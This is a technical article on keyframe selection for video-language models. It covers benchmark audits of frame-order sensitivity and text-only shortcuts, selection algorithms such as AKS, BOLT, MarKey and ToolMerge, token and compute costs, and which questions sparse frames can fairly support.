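Ok and Lee call sensitivity to frame choice a necessary but not sufficient condition for temporal reasoning. A question can depend on one particular frame. If a phone number appears for two seconds in an hour-long video, a model needs the right frame to read it but doesn't need to connect any events.

Whether it's necessary is less clear, especially for short clips. In a ten-second clip, the best and worst sets each contain three or four frames from every second. If the clip shows a man opening a door, both sets show the whole movement. A model that follows the order of the frames will answer correctly with both sets, and one that ignores it will probably do equally badly with both, so the FSS is about zero either way. This probably lowers the 5.5% for MVBench, whose median video lasts under a minute. Ok and Lee acknowledge that the measure may miss questions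 about order, duration or changes of state.

The audit's check against human judgment also suggests that it misses many questions that depend on time. One person rated 100 questions for how much they needed information about time. They gave high ratings to 97% of the questions where the best frames had helped, but also to 48% of those where the choice of frames had made little difference. One rater and 100 questions are too few to settle the matter.

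### Is the benchmark at fault, or the model?

All of these controls measure a model's behaviour, so if the model ignores frame order, every question will look as if order doesn't matter. Suppose a question has four options, and two of them, such as opening and closing, differ only in the order of events. With shuffled frames, a good model can still rule out the other two and guess right half the time.

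If 4% of a benchmark's questions needed frame order like this, and a model answered all of them correctly with ordered frames, shuffling the frames would lower its score by 2 points. If the model answered only 60% of them correctly, the same 2-point drop would mean that 20% of the questions needed order. A model that ignored order would show no drop, however many such questions there were.

Some of the models in Ok and Lee's audit are poor tests of whether a question depends on particular frames, because they seem to make little use of the frames they get. On MLVU, VideoLLaMA3-2B scored 42.8% with the best frames and 41.8% with the worst, while InternVL3.5-8B scored 72.6% and 53.4%. Including the smaller model therefore seems to pull the FSS of most questions towards zero. But InternVL3.5-8B gained only 2.3 points from the best frames on MVBench, so weak models don't explain the whole result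 there.

Model size alone doesn't remove the problem either. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters both kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. That figure understates the loss because it includes the accuracy a model would get by guessing. A model that falls from 50% to 41% on four-option questions keeps 82% of its accuracy but loses more than a third of its lead over chance.

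The TVBench audit separates the two explanations better by testing the same model on questions known to need frame order. Shuffling the frames lowered Tarsier-34B's score by 17.5 points on TVBench and 6.4 on MVBench, so the model can use order, but MVBench depends on it less. GPT-5 likewise fell to chance on TimeBlind's minimal pairs when the frames were shuffled. The older VideoChat2, by contrast, scored close to guessing on TVBench with both normal video (35.0%) and shuffled frames (34.7%), so its small drop on MVBench, from 51.0% to 49.8%, is weak evidence about that benchmark.

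Even a large drop doesn't show how a model knows the order. Models attach a position number to each frame, and *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* describes an experiment that reversed the frames while leaving the numbers unchanged. When asked which way something moved, Molmo2-8B gave the answer for the original video 67% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer for the reversed frames 65% of the time. The usual controls don't reveal this difference, since both models gain about 20 points from a full video over one frame.

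### An audit with 2026 models

Song and colleagues repeated this kind of audit on 115 multiple-choice benchmarks with much stronger models. They gave "attackers" increasing amounts of information about each question. They count a benchmark as broken when an attacker scores within 5 points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the video, usually 32 frames of it.

| What the attacker gets | Benchmarks that break at this stage |
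|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| The question as well | 13 |
| Other questions and answers from the benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of separate frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or one tenth of the video | 15 |
| Benchmarks that never break | 38 |

Text-based attacks that used no frames were enough to pass 35 of the 115 benchmarks. Adding a single frame was less effective than earlier studies might suggest. Among 78 benchmarks that the text-based attacks had failed to pass, a model given one frame came within 5 points of the full score on only eight. A model given captions of 32 separate frames, written by another model that didn't know the question, did so on 23.

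The share of benchmarks that could be passed without any frames rose from 19% of those released up to 2024 to 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from using language models to write questions, which can leave patterns that another language model picks up.

A benchmark can also break because it is too hard. If the reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores near chance, an attacker that guesses will come within 5 points of it. Gemini scored near chance on many of the benchmarks that broke on the answer options alone, so those may have been too hard for it at 32 frames.

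Of 18 benchmarks about time, six could be passed from the answer options alone, while ten resisted every shortcut tested. So it is possible to write questions that resist these shortcuts, and filtering can find more of them in existing benchmarks. Song and colleagues screened hundreds of thousands of questions and kept 840 of the hardest. GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to inspect the videos, scored 79.3% on these with video and 18.7% without. Human volunteers scored 55.0% with video.

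The nine open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0% with video. The question selection partly explains these low scores, because it removed questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text or one frame and questions that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames. It also explains why Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.4% from text alone, far below random guessing.

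## How are keyframes chosen, and how much computation do they save?

Models are given only a few frames mainly to reduce computation, and a few frames are enough for them to answer many benchmark questions. Using keyframes saves most of a video's tokens, but choosing them also takes computation, which a token count doesn't include.

### How many tokens keyframes save

The videos in VIP, the keyframe dataset by Himakunthala and colleagues, last 3.6 minutes on average. At 24 frames per second, that is 5,184 frames. Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens per video frame by default, and 280 at the high setting for dense text and small details.

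| What the model gets | Frames | Tokens at 70 per frame | Tokens at 280 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 5,184 | 362,880 | 1,451,520 |
| One frame per second | 216 | 15,120 | 60,480 |
| Eight keyframes | 8 | 560 | 2,240 |

Most of the saving comes from sampling one frame per second instead of sending every frame, which removes about 348,000 tokens at the default setting. Going from one frame per second to eight keyframes removes another 14,560. Hardly anyone sends every frame, so one frame per second is the fairer baseline, and eight keyframes use about 96% fewer tokens than that.

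The saving shrinks if the model receives the keyframes as separate images. Google counts a still image as 1,120 tokens, so eight keyframes take 8,960 tokens, only 41% fewer than the whole video at one frame per second. Setting the images to low resolution reduces the total to 2,240. Part of the saving also comes from leaving out the sound, which adds 25 tokens per second to a video, or 5,400 tokens here.

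The number of tokens grows quickly with video length. *BOLT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for picking frames, gives the example of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that uses 196 tokens per frame. An hour of video at 30 frames per second would take more than 20 million tokens, while 32 frames take 6,272.

### Removing near-duplicates

The algorithm that Himakunthala and colleagues wrote for VIP uses only the video itself. It has five steps:

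1. Katna, an open-source program, proposes candidate frames. It compares frames by colour, brightness, contrast and blur, and sorts similar ones into clusters. The team asks for more candidates than it needs, because too few could leave out something important.
2. The algorithm removes blurred candidates. It uses the Laplacian, a measure of how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which is low for a picture without sharp edges.
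3. Two object detectors, Detic and GRIT, list the objects in each remaining frame. Frames with hardly any objects go too, since these detectors normally find even small things in the background and a near-empty list suggests blur.
4. CLIP, a network that turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings, makes one embedding of each picture and another of its list of objects.
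5. For each frame, the algorithm measures how similar both embeddings are to those of the frames just before and after, and averages the results. It deletes the frame with the highest average, then repeats this step until the chosen number of frames is left.

The object list helps when the camera moves, because a new angle can change the picture a lot even though the same objects stay in view and little has happened.

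Suppose Katna proposes five frames from the kitchen video, and the algorithm should keep three. Frames A and B show the cup alone at the edge of the table, C and D show the cat beside it, and E shows the broken cup on the floor. These similarities are invented:

| Neighbouring frames | Pictures | Objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
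| C and D | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| D and E | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

A frame's score is its average similarity to its neighbours. In this example, the first and last frames have only one neighbour each, so their score is their similarity to that neighbour.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.60 | A |
| 2 | | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.60 | C |

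The algorithm keeps B, D and E, which are the cup alone, the cat beside it and the broken cup. Deleting one frame at a time matters because A and B had the two highest scores in the first round, and deleting them together would have removed both pictures of the cup alone. Once A was gone, B no longer had a near-copy next to it, and its score fell.

If the target were two frames, the algorithm would remove one more. With a made-up similarity of 0.74 between B and D, the scores would be 0.74 for B, 0.67 for D and 0.60 for E, so it would remove B. The remaining frames, D and E, would show the cat beside the cup and then the pieces, but not the cup standing safely before the cat came.

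VIP makes one exception to the rule. Because people are the main subject of most of its videos, the algorithm deletes a frame showing a person only if a neighbouring frame also shows one. If A had shown the cat's owner and B had not, the algorithm would have kept A and deleted B in the first round.

None of these steps uses a question, so every question about the video gets the same keyframes. This suits a dataset whose makers choose the frames once, but choosing frames for a particular question can often give better results.

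### Matching frames to the question

The simplest way to choose keyframes is to rank the frames by how closely their embeddings match the question's, much as Ok and Lee did in their audit, but without using the correct answer. With a budget of K frames, the selector takes the K closest, which is called top-K selection.

Suppose the question is "What did the cat do to the cup?", the budget is four frames, and a longer version of the kitchen video has these eight candidates with invented similarities:

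| Frame | What it shows | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A title card | 0.10 |
| 2 | The cat pats the cup | 0.90 |
| 3 | The same, moments later | 0.80 |
| 4 | The view from the window | 0.10 |
| 5 | The cat sits beside the cup | 0.50 |
| 6 | The same, moments later | 0.48 |
| 7 | The cup in mid-air | 0.42 |
| 8 | The broken cup on the floor | 0.40 |

Top-K selection takes frames 2, 3, 5 and 6. All four show the cat with the cup, and none shows what became of it.

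Adaptive keyframe sampling, or AKS, tries to avoid this by also spreading the frames over the video. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*, look for the set of frames I that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ s(Q, Fₜ) + λ · c(I)

The first part adds up the similarity s between the question Q and each chosen frame Fₜ. The second part, c(I), measures how evenly the chosen frames cover the video. It splits the video into halves, then quarters and so on, and subtracts a penalty whenever one half of a segment gets more frames than the other. The weight λ sets how much coverage counts.

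Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so AKS approximates it. It compares the average similarity of the top frames with the average of all frames. If the gap is larger than a threshold, the relevant moments stand out, and AKS takes the top frames. Otherwise it splits the video and the budget in half and repeats the check on each half.

With a threshold of 0.3, AKS first compares the top four frames, which average 0.67, with all eight, which average 0.46. The gap of 0.21 is below the threshold, so AKS splits the video and gives each half two frames. In the first half, the top two frames average 0.85 and all four average 0.475. This gap of 0.375 exceeds the threshold, so AKS takes the top two, frames 2 and 3. In the second half, the gap is only 0.04, so AKS splits again and takes the best frame from each pair, frames 5 and 7. The selection now includes the cup in mid-air.

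With a threshold of zero, AKS becomes top-K selection, and with a very high threshold it takes the best frame from each equal part of the video. Tang and colleagues got their best results with a low threshold on LongVideoBench, where many questions concern a single moment, and with a higher one on Video-MME, where more questions draw on several moments.

BOLT uses inverse transform sampling, which needs no splitting. It first rescales the similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then raises them to a power α:

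rᵢ = ((sᵢ − min) / (max − min))^α

In effect, the selector lays the frames end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its rescaled score r. It then places marks at equal intervals along the line and selects the frame at each mark. Frames with higher scores tend to get more marks, but a run of frames with modest scores can also contain one.

For the eight frames with α = 2, frame 2 covers the first 39% of the line, frame 3 extends to 69%, frame 5 extends to 79%, and frames 6, 7 and 8 cover the rest. The title card and the window have no length. The marks at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% fall on frames 2, 3, 5 and 8, so this time the selected frames include the broken cup.

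A larger α favours the best matches more strongly. At α = 3, two of the four marks would land on frame 3, wasting one of the four places, though such repeats are less likely when the video has hundreds of candidate frames. Liu and colleagues found that values between 2.5 and 3.5 worked well.

All of these methods assume that a frame resembling the question helps to answer it. In the example, the frame with the broken cup scored low because the cat wasn't in it, yet that frame is the best evidence of what the cat did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may not reflect relevance when a question requires reasoning.

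### Counting what each frame adds

In *MarKey*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a frame's value depends on which frames the selector has already chosen. Their example is a question about how many times someone crosses a stream. Several frames of the same crossing may all match the question well, but only the first helps with the count. A frame of a different crossing is more useful, even if it matches the question less closely.

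MarKey therefore picks one frame at a time and rescores all the others after each pick. The score combines three things:

- relevance, which is the similarity between the frame and the question;
- coverage gain, which is how much better the chosen frames would represent the whole video if this frame joined them;
- a redundancy penalty, which is the frame's similarity to the most similar frame already chosen.

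MarKey measures coverage by how closely each moment of the video resembles the most similar frame already chosen. A candidate frame improves coverage only at moments it matches better than any chosen frame does, and its coverage gain is the average improvement. Comparing every candidate with every moment of a long video would be slow, so MarKey compares candidates with a small set of representative frames instead. It also compares each candidate with only a limited number of the frames already chosen.

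In the kitchen example, suppose MarKey has already picked frame 2 and gives the redundancy penalty full weight, with coverage left out for simplicity. Frame 3 is nearly identical to frame 2 (similarity 0.96), so its score drops from 0.80 to −0.16. The frame showing the cup in mid-air has a similarity of only 0.30 to frame 2, so its score drops from 0.42 to 0.12, and MarKey picks it second.

*QCA* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) cuts the video into 12 equal segments and divides the frame budget among them before picking any frames. Segments get more frames if they match the question, differ from the rest of the video or change a lot within themselves. In each segment, the selector starts with the best match, then adds the frames that look most different from those it has, as long as they score at least 70% as high as the best match.

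### Splitting the question among tools

A single similarity score for a whole question can hide which parts of the question a frame matches. *Decomposing Queries into Tool Calls for Long-Video Keyframe Retrieval* (Shlapentokh-Rothman, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about a man in a yellow jacket crossing a river. A frame of an empty river might match this question fairly well without helping to answer it.

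The ToolMerge method starts with a language model that reads only the question and its options. The model splits them into separate searches, in this case "person crossing river", "man in yellow jacket" and "river". One tool compares a search phrase with whole frames, and another compares it with regions inside a frame, which suits people and objects. Each search ranks every frame from best to worst match.

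The language model also decides how to combine the rankings. With AND, a frame gets the worst of its ranks, so it has to do well in every search. If the frame of the empty river ranks 90th, 250th and 1st in the three searches, its combined rank is 250. A frame that ranks 4th, 6th and 3rd gets 6, so it ranks higher. With OR, a frame gets its best rank, which suits a question that either of two things could answer. ToolMerge uses ranks because scores from different tools aren't on the same scale, although raw scores did about as well in the team's tests.

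A third tool reads any text on the screen, and another language model checks whether it is relevant. Frames with relevant text go to the top of the ranking. Finally, ToolMerge selects frames that are at least a minimum time apart, which is ten seconds for eight keyframes from a 3.6-minute video. This works well for separate scenes, but it could prevent ToolMerge from selecting frames both just before and just after a quick event.

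*Where to Focus* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a language model to weigh three kinds of evidence: detected objects, the match with the whole scene, and subtitles. Subtitles would get little weight for a question about the colour of a car, but more for a question about why someone left.

### Answering first and looking again

The other selectors choose all their frames before the model receives any. HypoKFS, from *Reason First, Retrieve What Matters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead has the model answer first, using a few evenly spaced frames. If the model gives one option a probability of at least 80%, HypoKFS keeps that answer and stops searching.

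Suppose the options for the kitchen question get 50% ("It knocked the cup off the table"), 35% ("It drank from the cup"), 10% and 5%. No option reaches 80% alone, but the first two add up to 85%, so HypoKFS keeps them and drops the rest.

HypoKFS then looks for frames that help tell the two options apart. A frame of the cat with its face near the cup might match both options at 0.60, so it wouldn't help choose between them. A frame of the broken cup might match the first at 0.50 and the second at 0.20. It scores higher because of the 0.30 difference, even though it matches both options less well. Frames far in time from those already chosen get a small bonus. The model answers again with the new frames, and if the answer is still uncertain, HypoKFS does one more round.

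HypoKFS can fail if a confident wrong answer ends the search at once or a correct option with a low initial probability drops out early. On Video-MME, the right answer was among the model's top two after the first pass 89.4% of the time. HypoKFS also needs a list of possible answers, which multiple-choice questions provide. For open questions, the model would have to draft the candidates itself.

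### What selection costs

A selector that picks eight frames from a 3.6-minute video usually has to process many more. At one candidate frame per second, the matching network processes 216 frames so that the larger model can process eight. Selection therefore reduces tokens by a larger proportion than it reduces computation.

Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues timed each part of ToolMerge on a ten-minute video, sampled at one frame per second, with one search for each of its two matching tools:

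| Step | How often | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Processing frames for whole-picture matching | Once per video | 52 |
| Processing frames for region matching | Once per video | 44 |
| Reading on-screen text | Once per video | 30 |
| Planning the searches | Once per question | 1.67 |
| Running both searches | Once per question | 0.05 |
| Checking the on-screen text | Once per question | 16 |
| Answering from the chosen frames | Once per question | 0.45 |

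For a single question, choosing the frames took about 144 seconds and answering took less than half a second. The first three steps don't depend on the question, so with ten questions about the same video they would take 12.6 seconds per question. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues don't report how long answering from all 600 frames takes, so the net saving in computation is unknown. ToolMerge is much faster than describing every frame in words, which took 428 seconds for the same video.

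Whether a selector can reuse computation between questions depends on its matching network. CLIP embeds images and text separately, so a new question needs only one new embedding. BLIP, which Tang and colleagues use in AKS, processes the frame and the question together, according to Wang and colleagues, so at least part of the computation has to be repeated for every question.

*One Ranking, Any Budget* (2026) points out that AKS also has to run again whenever the frame budget changes. Rerunning it takes less computation, because Tang and colleagues store the similarity scores and only the splitting has to be repeated.

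Selectors can also save computation by scoring fewer candidate frames. When Tang and colleagues scored one frame every ten seconds instead of every second, AKS lost some accuracy but still beat uniform sampling on LongVideoBench. At that lower rate, a selector scores about 22 frames of a 3.6-minute video instead of 216, but it is more likely to miss a brief event.

HypoKFS skips matching when the first answer has high confidence. According to Hu and colleagues, matching takes about 54% of the running time in conventional selectors, while HypoKFS applies it to only 1.3% of a video's frames. The 1.3% may exaggerate the difference if it counts every frame of the original video. A selector that checks one frame per second of a 24-frame-per-second video matches only about 4% of the frames, so HypoKFS would match roughly a third as many.

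All of these selectors use existing networks without further training. Others must first be trained to choose frames, which takes additional computation. Liu and colleagues report that training one of them, Frame-Voyager, takes 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Models that fetch their own frames

Google extended the idea of looking again on 1 September 2026, when it released its agentic mode for three Gemini models. In this mode, the model requests sections of a video as it works. Doshi and Lučić (2026) explain in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* that the model also chooses whether to load the frames, the sound or the transcript.

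In an example from Google's developer guide, the model answers a question about a lecture's three main arguments. It first goes through the transcript to find the topics, then loads frames to check the slides. In the kitchen video, it might find the crash in the audio and then request many frames from the second before it.

The token saving of up to 88% and the accuracy gain of up to 7% are relative to sending one frame per second. An hour of video normally takes about 342,000 tokens at Google's default rates for frames and sound, so an 88% saving would leave about 41,000. Doshi and Lučić report that costs fall by up to 66%. This saving is probably smaller because the model also reasons about where to look, and Google counts that reasoning separately as thought tokens.

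PPC Land, a marketing news site, noticed that the benchmark with the largest token saving (88%) had the smallest gain in accuracy, while the one with the largest gain (7%) had the smallest saving. It also pointed out that a developer who already filters the footage would start from a different baseline. The 88% is a saving over sending the whole video at one frame per second, not over using a good frame selector.

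The advantage is largest for long recordings. Google warns that on clips shorter than five minutes, which would include the average VIP video, the extra steps can slightly delay the answer. It suggests the ordinary one-pass mode for short clips when speed matters, or for tasks that need precision across every frame, such as checking that the cat never touched the cup.

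## When do keyframes keep a video's meaning, and when do they lose it?

Saving tokens is only worthwhile if the remaining frames still contain what the model needs. One way to check is to add frames and see how much the score improves. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues ran two models on LongVideoBench and Video-MME with no frames, with 8 uniformly sampled frames and with 32:

| Model and benchmark | No frames | 8 frames | 32 frames | Share of the 32-frame gain reached with 8 |
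|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LongVideoBench | 42.6% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Video-MME | 44.5% | 57.9% | 67.3% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, LongVideoBench | 38.0% | 56.2% | 64.4% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, Video-MME | 38.7% | 64.0% | 70.6% | 79% |

So a few frames contain much of the information needed to answer these benchmarks' questions. This does not show that they keep most of a video's meaning, because scores on a benchmark with few questions about motion will drop little when the motion is lost.

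### The best frames against the worst

Ok and Lee's audit shows how much the choice of frames matters. Besides the 32 frames that best and worst matched the question and its correct answer, Ok and Lee tried uniform sampling and frames matched to the question alone. These are the average scores of their eight models:

| Benchmark | Worst frames | Uniform sampling | Best frames, question only | Best frames, question and answer |
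|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 47.4% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| NExT-QA | 56.8% | 59.4% | 58.5% | 59.2% |
| EgoSchema | 32.7% | 38.1% | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| MLVU | 44.1% | 51.5% | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| LongVideoBench | 41.4% | 45.2% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Video-MME | 38.6% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 49.7% |

The gap between the last column and the first averages 3.5 points on the three benchmarks with short videos and 10.2 on the three with long ones. Any 32 frames spread over a short clip show most of what happens, but in an hour-long film the worst frames can miss the relevant scene completely.

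On the long benchmarks, a selector can gain less than the 10.2-point gap between the best and worst frames, because uniform sampling already scored 6.3 points above the worst frames. The best frames scored another 3.9 points higher, but choosing them required knowing the correct answer. Frames matched to the question alone beat uniform sampling by only 1.5 points on the long benchmarks and scored 1.7 points below it on the short ones.

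### Why the window oracle is too optimistic

Ok and Lee also estimated how much a perfect selector could add. Their "window oracle" slides a 32-frame window along the video and runs the model at each position, up to 50 times. A question counts as correct if the model answers it correctly on any window. On this measure, the models scored 25.2 points above uniform sampling on the long benchmarks and 9.9 points above it on the short ones.

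Taking the best of many tries gives credit for lucky guesses. With four options, someone guessing at random has a 1 − (3/4)ⁿ chance of being right at least once in n independent tries, which is 76% for five tries and 99.7% for twenty.

A real model often gives the same answer to similar windows, so its tries aren't independent and its score is inflated less than a guesser's. The results still contain signs of inflation. SmolVLM2-256M, the smallest of the eight models, scored 30.8% on Video-MME with uniform sampling, which is close to chance. With the window oracle it scored 67.5%, the largest gain of any model. It seems unlikely that such a weak model could understand two thirds of the questions just by being shown the right frames.

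On Video-MME, the oracle also added 25.1 points on questions where the choice of frames had made little difference, compared with 31.6 points on questions where the best frames had helped. Ok and Lee acknowledge that the oracle may exaggerate the room for improvement.

Oracle frames, which are known from a benchmark's construction to contain the evidence, avoid this problem because the model gets only one try. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues built the Molmo-2 Moments benchmark, in which each question comes from a description of one clip, typically 10 to 20 seconds long, within a longer video. GPT-4o scored 39.3% with eight uniformly sampled frames and 77.9% with eight frames from the described clip.

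Part of that 38.6-point gap comes from how the team chose the questions. They removed any question that GPT-4.1 Mini could answer from eight uniformly sampled frames, and any that two models both got wrong when given frames from the right clip. The result shows how much finding the right moment can matter for questions that need it, but not how common such questions are.

### What selectors gain at the same frame budget

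Real selectors fall between uniform sampling and oracle frames. This table gives their gains over uniform sampling, in points, with the same number of frames:

| Selector | Source of the result | Model and frames | LongVideoBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCA | Its developers, Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 64 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| ToolMerge | Its developers, Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
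| AKS | Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 64 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| AKS | Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| BOLT | Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Top-K selection | Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, 64 | +1.3 | −0.2 |

Developers of keyframe selectors report gains of about 2 to 4 points for their own methods, and smaller gains or none for competing ones. They may have tuned their own methods more carefully, and the settings also differ. For example, Peng and colleagues ran AKS with a different matching network and twice as many frames. Small differences may also be noise, since one point on LongVideoBench is about 13 questions.

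Much of ToolMerge's advantage on Video-MME comes from its tool for reading on-screen text. Without that tool, its score with 32 frames fell from 70.6% to 66.7%, slightly below the 67.3% for uniform sampling.

In *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025) ran four small models on the same frames, up to 96 per video. They had no question-guided selector of their own to promote. On Video-MME, all four models scored higher with uniform sampling than with either of two selectors, by 0.9 to 3.0 points over the better one. Results on MVBench were mixed, and one selector raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 64.3% to 68.4%. The results show that replacing evenly spaced frames with ones chosen as informative can lower a score, but they don't show whether question-guided selection works, because both selectors ignore the question.

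The gains also depend on the frame budget. In *Divide, then Ground*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested AKS with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LongVideoBench. AKS beat uniform sampling by 2.4 points with 32 frames but trailed it by 1.5 points with 128. With enough frames, uniform sampling probably catches most relevant moments, while a selector that concentrates on a few can miss the rest.

Li and colleagues also separated localized questions, which concern one part of a video ("What kind of bike is the man riding?"), from global questions, which concern all of it ("What title best summarizes this video?"). Their selector consistently beat uniform sampling on localized questions, but uniform sampling did about as well on global questions, and sometimes better.

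*MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial understanding, likewise found no improvement from AKS. Its questions require a model to combine information from the whole video, so frames spread evenly across it worked better than consecutive frames from one part.

### What falls between the frames

Keyframe selection can only help with facts that one frame shows or a few frames show together. If frames are Δ seconds apart and an event lasts d seconds, the chance that a frame lands inside the event is d/Δ, up to 1. Eight uniformly sampled frames from the average VIP video are 27 seconds apart, so one would land inside a one-second event about 4% of the time.

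Such events are the subject of *Moment-Video*, whose annotators timed 609 of them and found that 87.7% lasted a second or less. Its accuracy figures at four frame rates show how much models gain from seeing more of the video:

| Frames per second | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| 5 | 38.3% | 36.2% | 24.8% | 26.4% |
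| 8 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| 16 | 36.6% | 34.9% | 25.7% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 11.4 points between one and five frames per second, then stopped improving. The Qwen models gained less, but they received at most 128 frames, so their actual frame rate was lower on longer videos. People scored 84.3% on a sample of the questions.

Missing frames explain only part of the difference between models and people. Two reviewers looked at the frames that open models received at eight frames per second and judged them sufficient to answer at least 278 of 300 questions. The models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those questions correctly.

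Question-guided selection didn't solve the problem either. With 64 frames, AKS changed the scores of three models by less than one point, and it captured fewer of the annotated events than uniform sampling did (567 versus 582).

**Repetition.** To follow a regular movement, a viewer needs more than two frames per cycle. If someone claps twice a second and a model gets one frame per second, the hands could be in the same position in every frame and appear not to move. *Counting Beyond Frames* (2026) attributes the difficulty of counting to repetitions unfolding between the sampled frames. Counting was the hardest task on Moment-Video for most models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on it rose from 19.7% to 30.1% when the rate increased from one to five frames per second.

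Two timestamped frames show how far a cup moved and how long it took, which gives its average speed, but they can't show whether it slid steadily or shot forward and stopped. Judging how hard a cat hit the cup takes at least three positions close together in time, because the force depends on how quickly the cup's speed changed.

Two ordered frames are enough to show that a person crossed a room from left to right, but not which way a wheel turned, because three quarters of a turn clockwise looks the same as a quarter turn anticlockwise.

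Models often get direction wrong even when the frames show it. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-Video-7B on simple videos made to show a shape moving left, right, up or down. The model chose the correct direction 27.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A small classifier trained on the output of the model's vision encoder got 99.8%, so the direction was present in the frames and in the encoder's features, and more frames would not have fixed the failure. After training on 100,000 synthetic videos with the encoder unchanged, the model reached 99.7% on the simplest kind of video.

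Human results are a better guide to what sparse frames lose, because people can use motion when they see it. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), people became markedly better at judging counts and whether sound and picture were in sync as the rate rose from 2 to 5 and then 30 frames per second, but their judgments of size, material and location changed little. The most extreme case is *Time Blindness*, whose videos hide shapes in moving noise. Three people recognized more than 95% of the content at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and none at 1.

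Models can answer many questions about as well at a low frame rate. On *SAW-Bench* (2026), which asks about the space around the person filming, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.6% at one frame per second and 49.3% at six. Only one of the six question types, planning the route back, clearly benefited from a higher rate. *Beyond Description* (2025) reports only marginal gains from higher rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about fine details of actions. That could mean the questions don't need more frames, or that these models can't use them.

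### Choosing frames for an answer or for a test

A selector that finds the right moment in a video helps someone who wants an answer, but in a test it can do part of the task the test is meant to measure. On Molmo-2 Moments, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.9% with eight uniformly sampled frames and 61.6% with the eight that best matched the question and its options. The 25.7-point gain came from the selector.

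Using the answer options to select frames can reveal the answer as well as the location. Shlapentokh-Rothman and colleagues note that selectors which use a single text query typically match frames to the question and answer options together. Suppose the question is "What knocked the cup off the table?", with a cat, a dog, a child and a gust of wind as options. If the video shows a cat but no dog or child, the selector will mostly pick frames of the cat. A model could then choose "a cat" because it is the only option in the pictures, without connecting it to the cup.

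Selecting frames by matching them to the correct answer is worse still. On EgoSchema, it raised the average score of Ok and Lee's models by 5.0 points over matching to the question alone. A tester can check for this leak by using a wrong option in place of the correct answer when selecting frames. If the model tends to choose whichever option was used to select the frames, the selection is revealing the answer.

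A selector that doesn't use the question can't leak the answer in this way, but it may drop the evidence needed to answer it. VIP's algorithm did this when it cut the kitchen video to two frames, neither of which showed the cup standing alone. No model could tell from those frames whether the cat had been there all along.

Question-guided selectors can also drop evidence, because they choose frames that match what the question mentions. *HFS* (2025), which presents a trained selector, gives the example of a question about whether a television is on. Top-K selection found the television, but in a frame where it was off. Ok and Lee describe a similar failure with "Did the yellow object leave the scene?". The matching network favored frames that showed the object, but the answer depended on frames without it.

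A test can avoid both problems if its makers choose the frames before writing any questions, then write only questions answerable from those frames. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since the questions no longer cover everything in the video. But every model gets the same evidence, and a missing frame can't be the cause of a wrong answer.

### Which questions can a keyframe test fairly ask?

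A question is fair if a person who sees only the keyframes can answer it. To test sequential reasoning, it should also be impossible to answer from any one of them. The three kitchen keyframes, which show the cup alone, the cat beside it and the broken cup on the floor, meet this standard for some questions and not for others:

| Question | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cat arrive before or after the cup broke? | Yes | The order of the frames settles it |
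| Is the broken cup the one that stood on the table? | Yes, if its pattern is visible | Both frames show the same object |
| What most likely broke the cup? | Yes, as a question about likelihood | Another cause could fall between the frames |
| Which way did the cup slide along the table? | Only if two frames show it at different places | It must also have moved in one direction |
| How many times did the cat pat the cup? | No | The pats fall between the frames |
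| How hard did the cat hit it? | No | The frames don't show the change in speed |
| Did anyone else come into the kitchen? | No | Someone could have come and gone in a gap |

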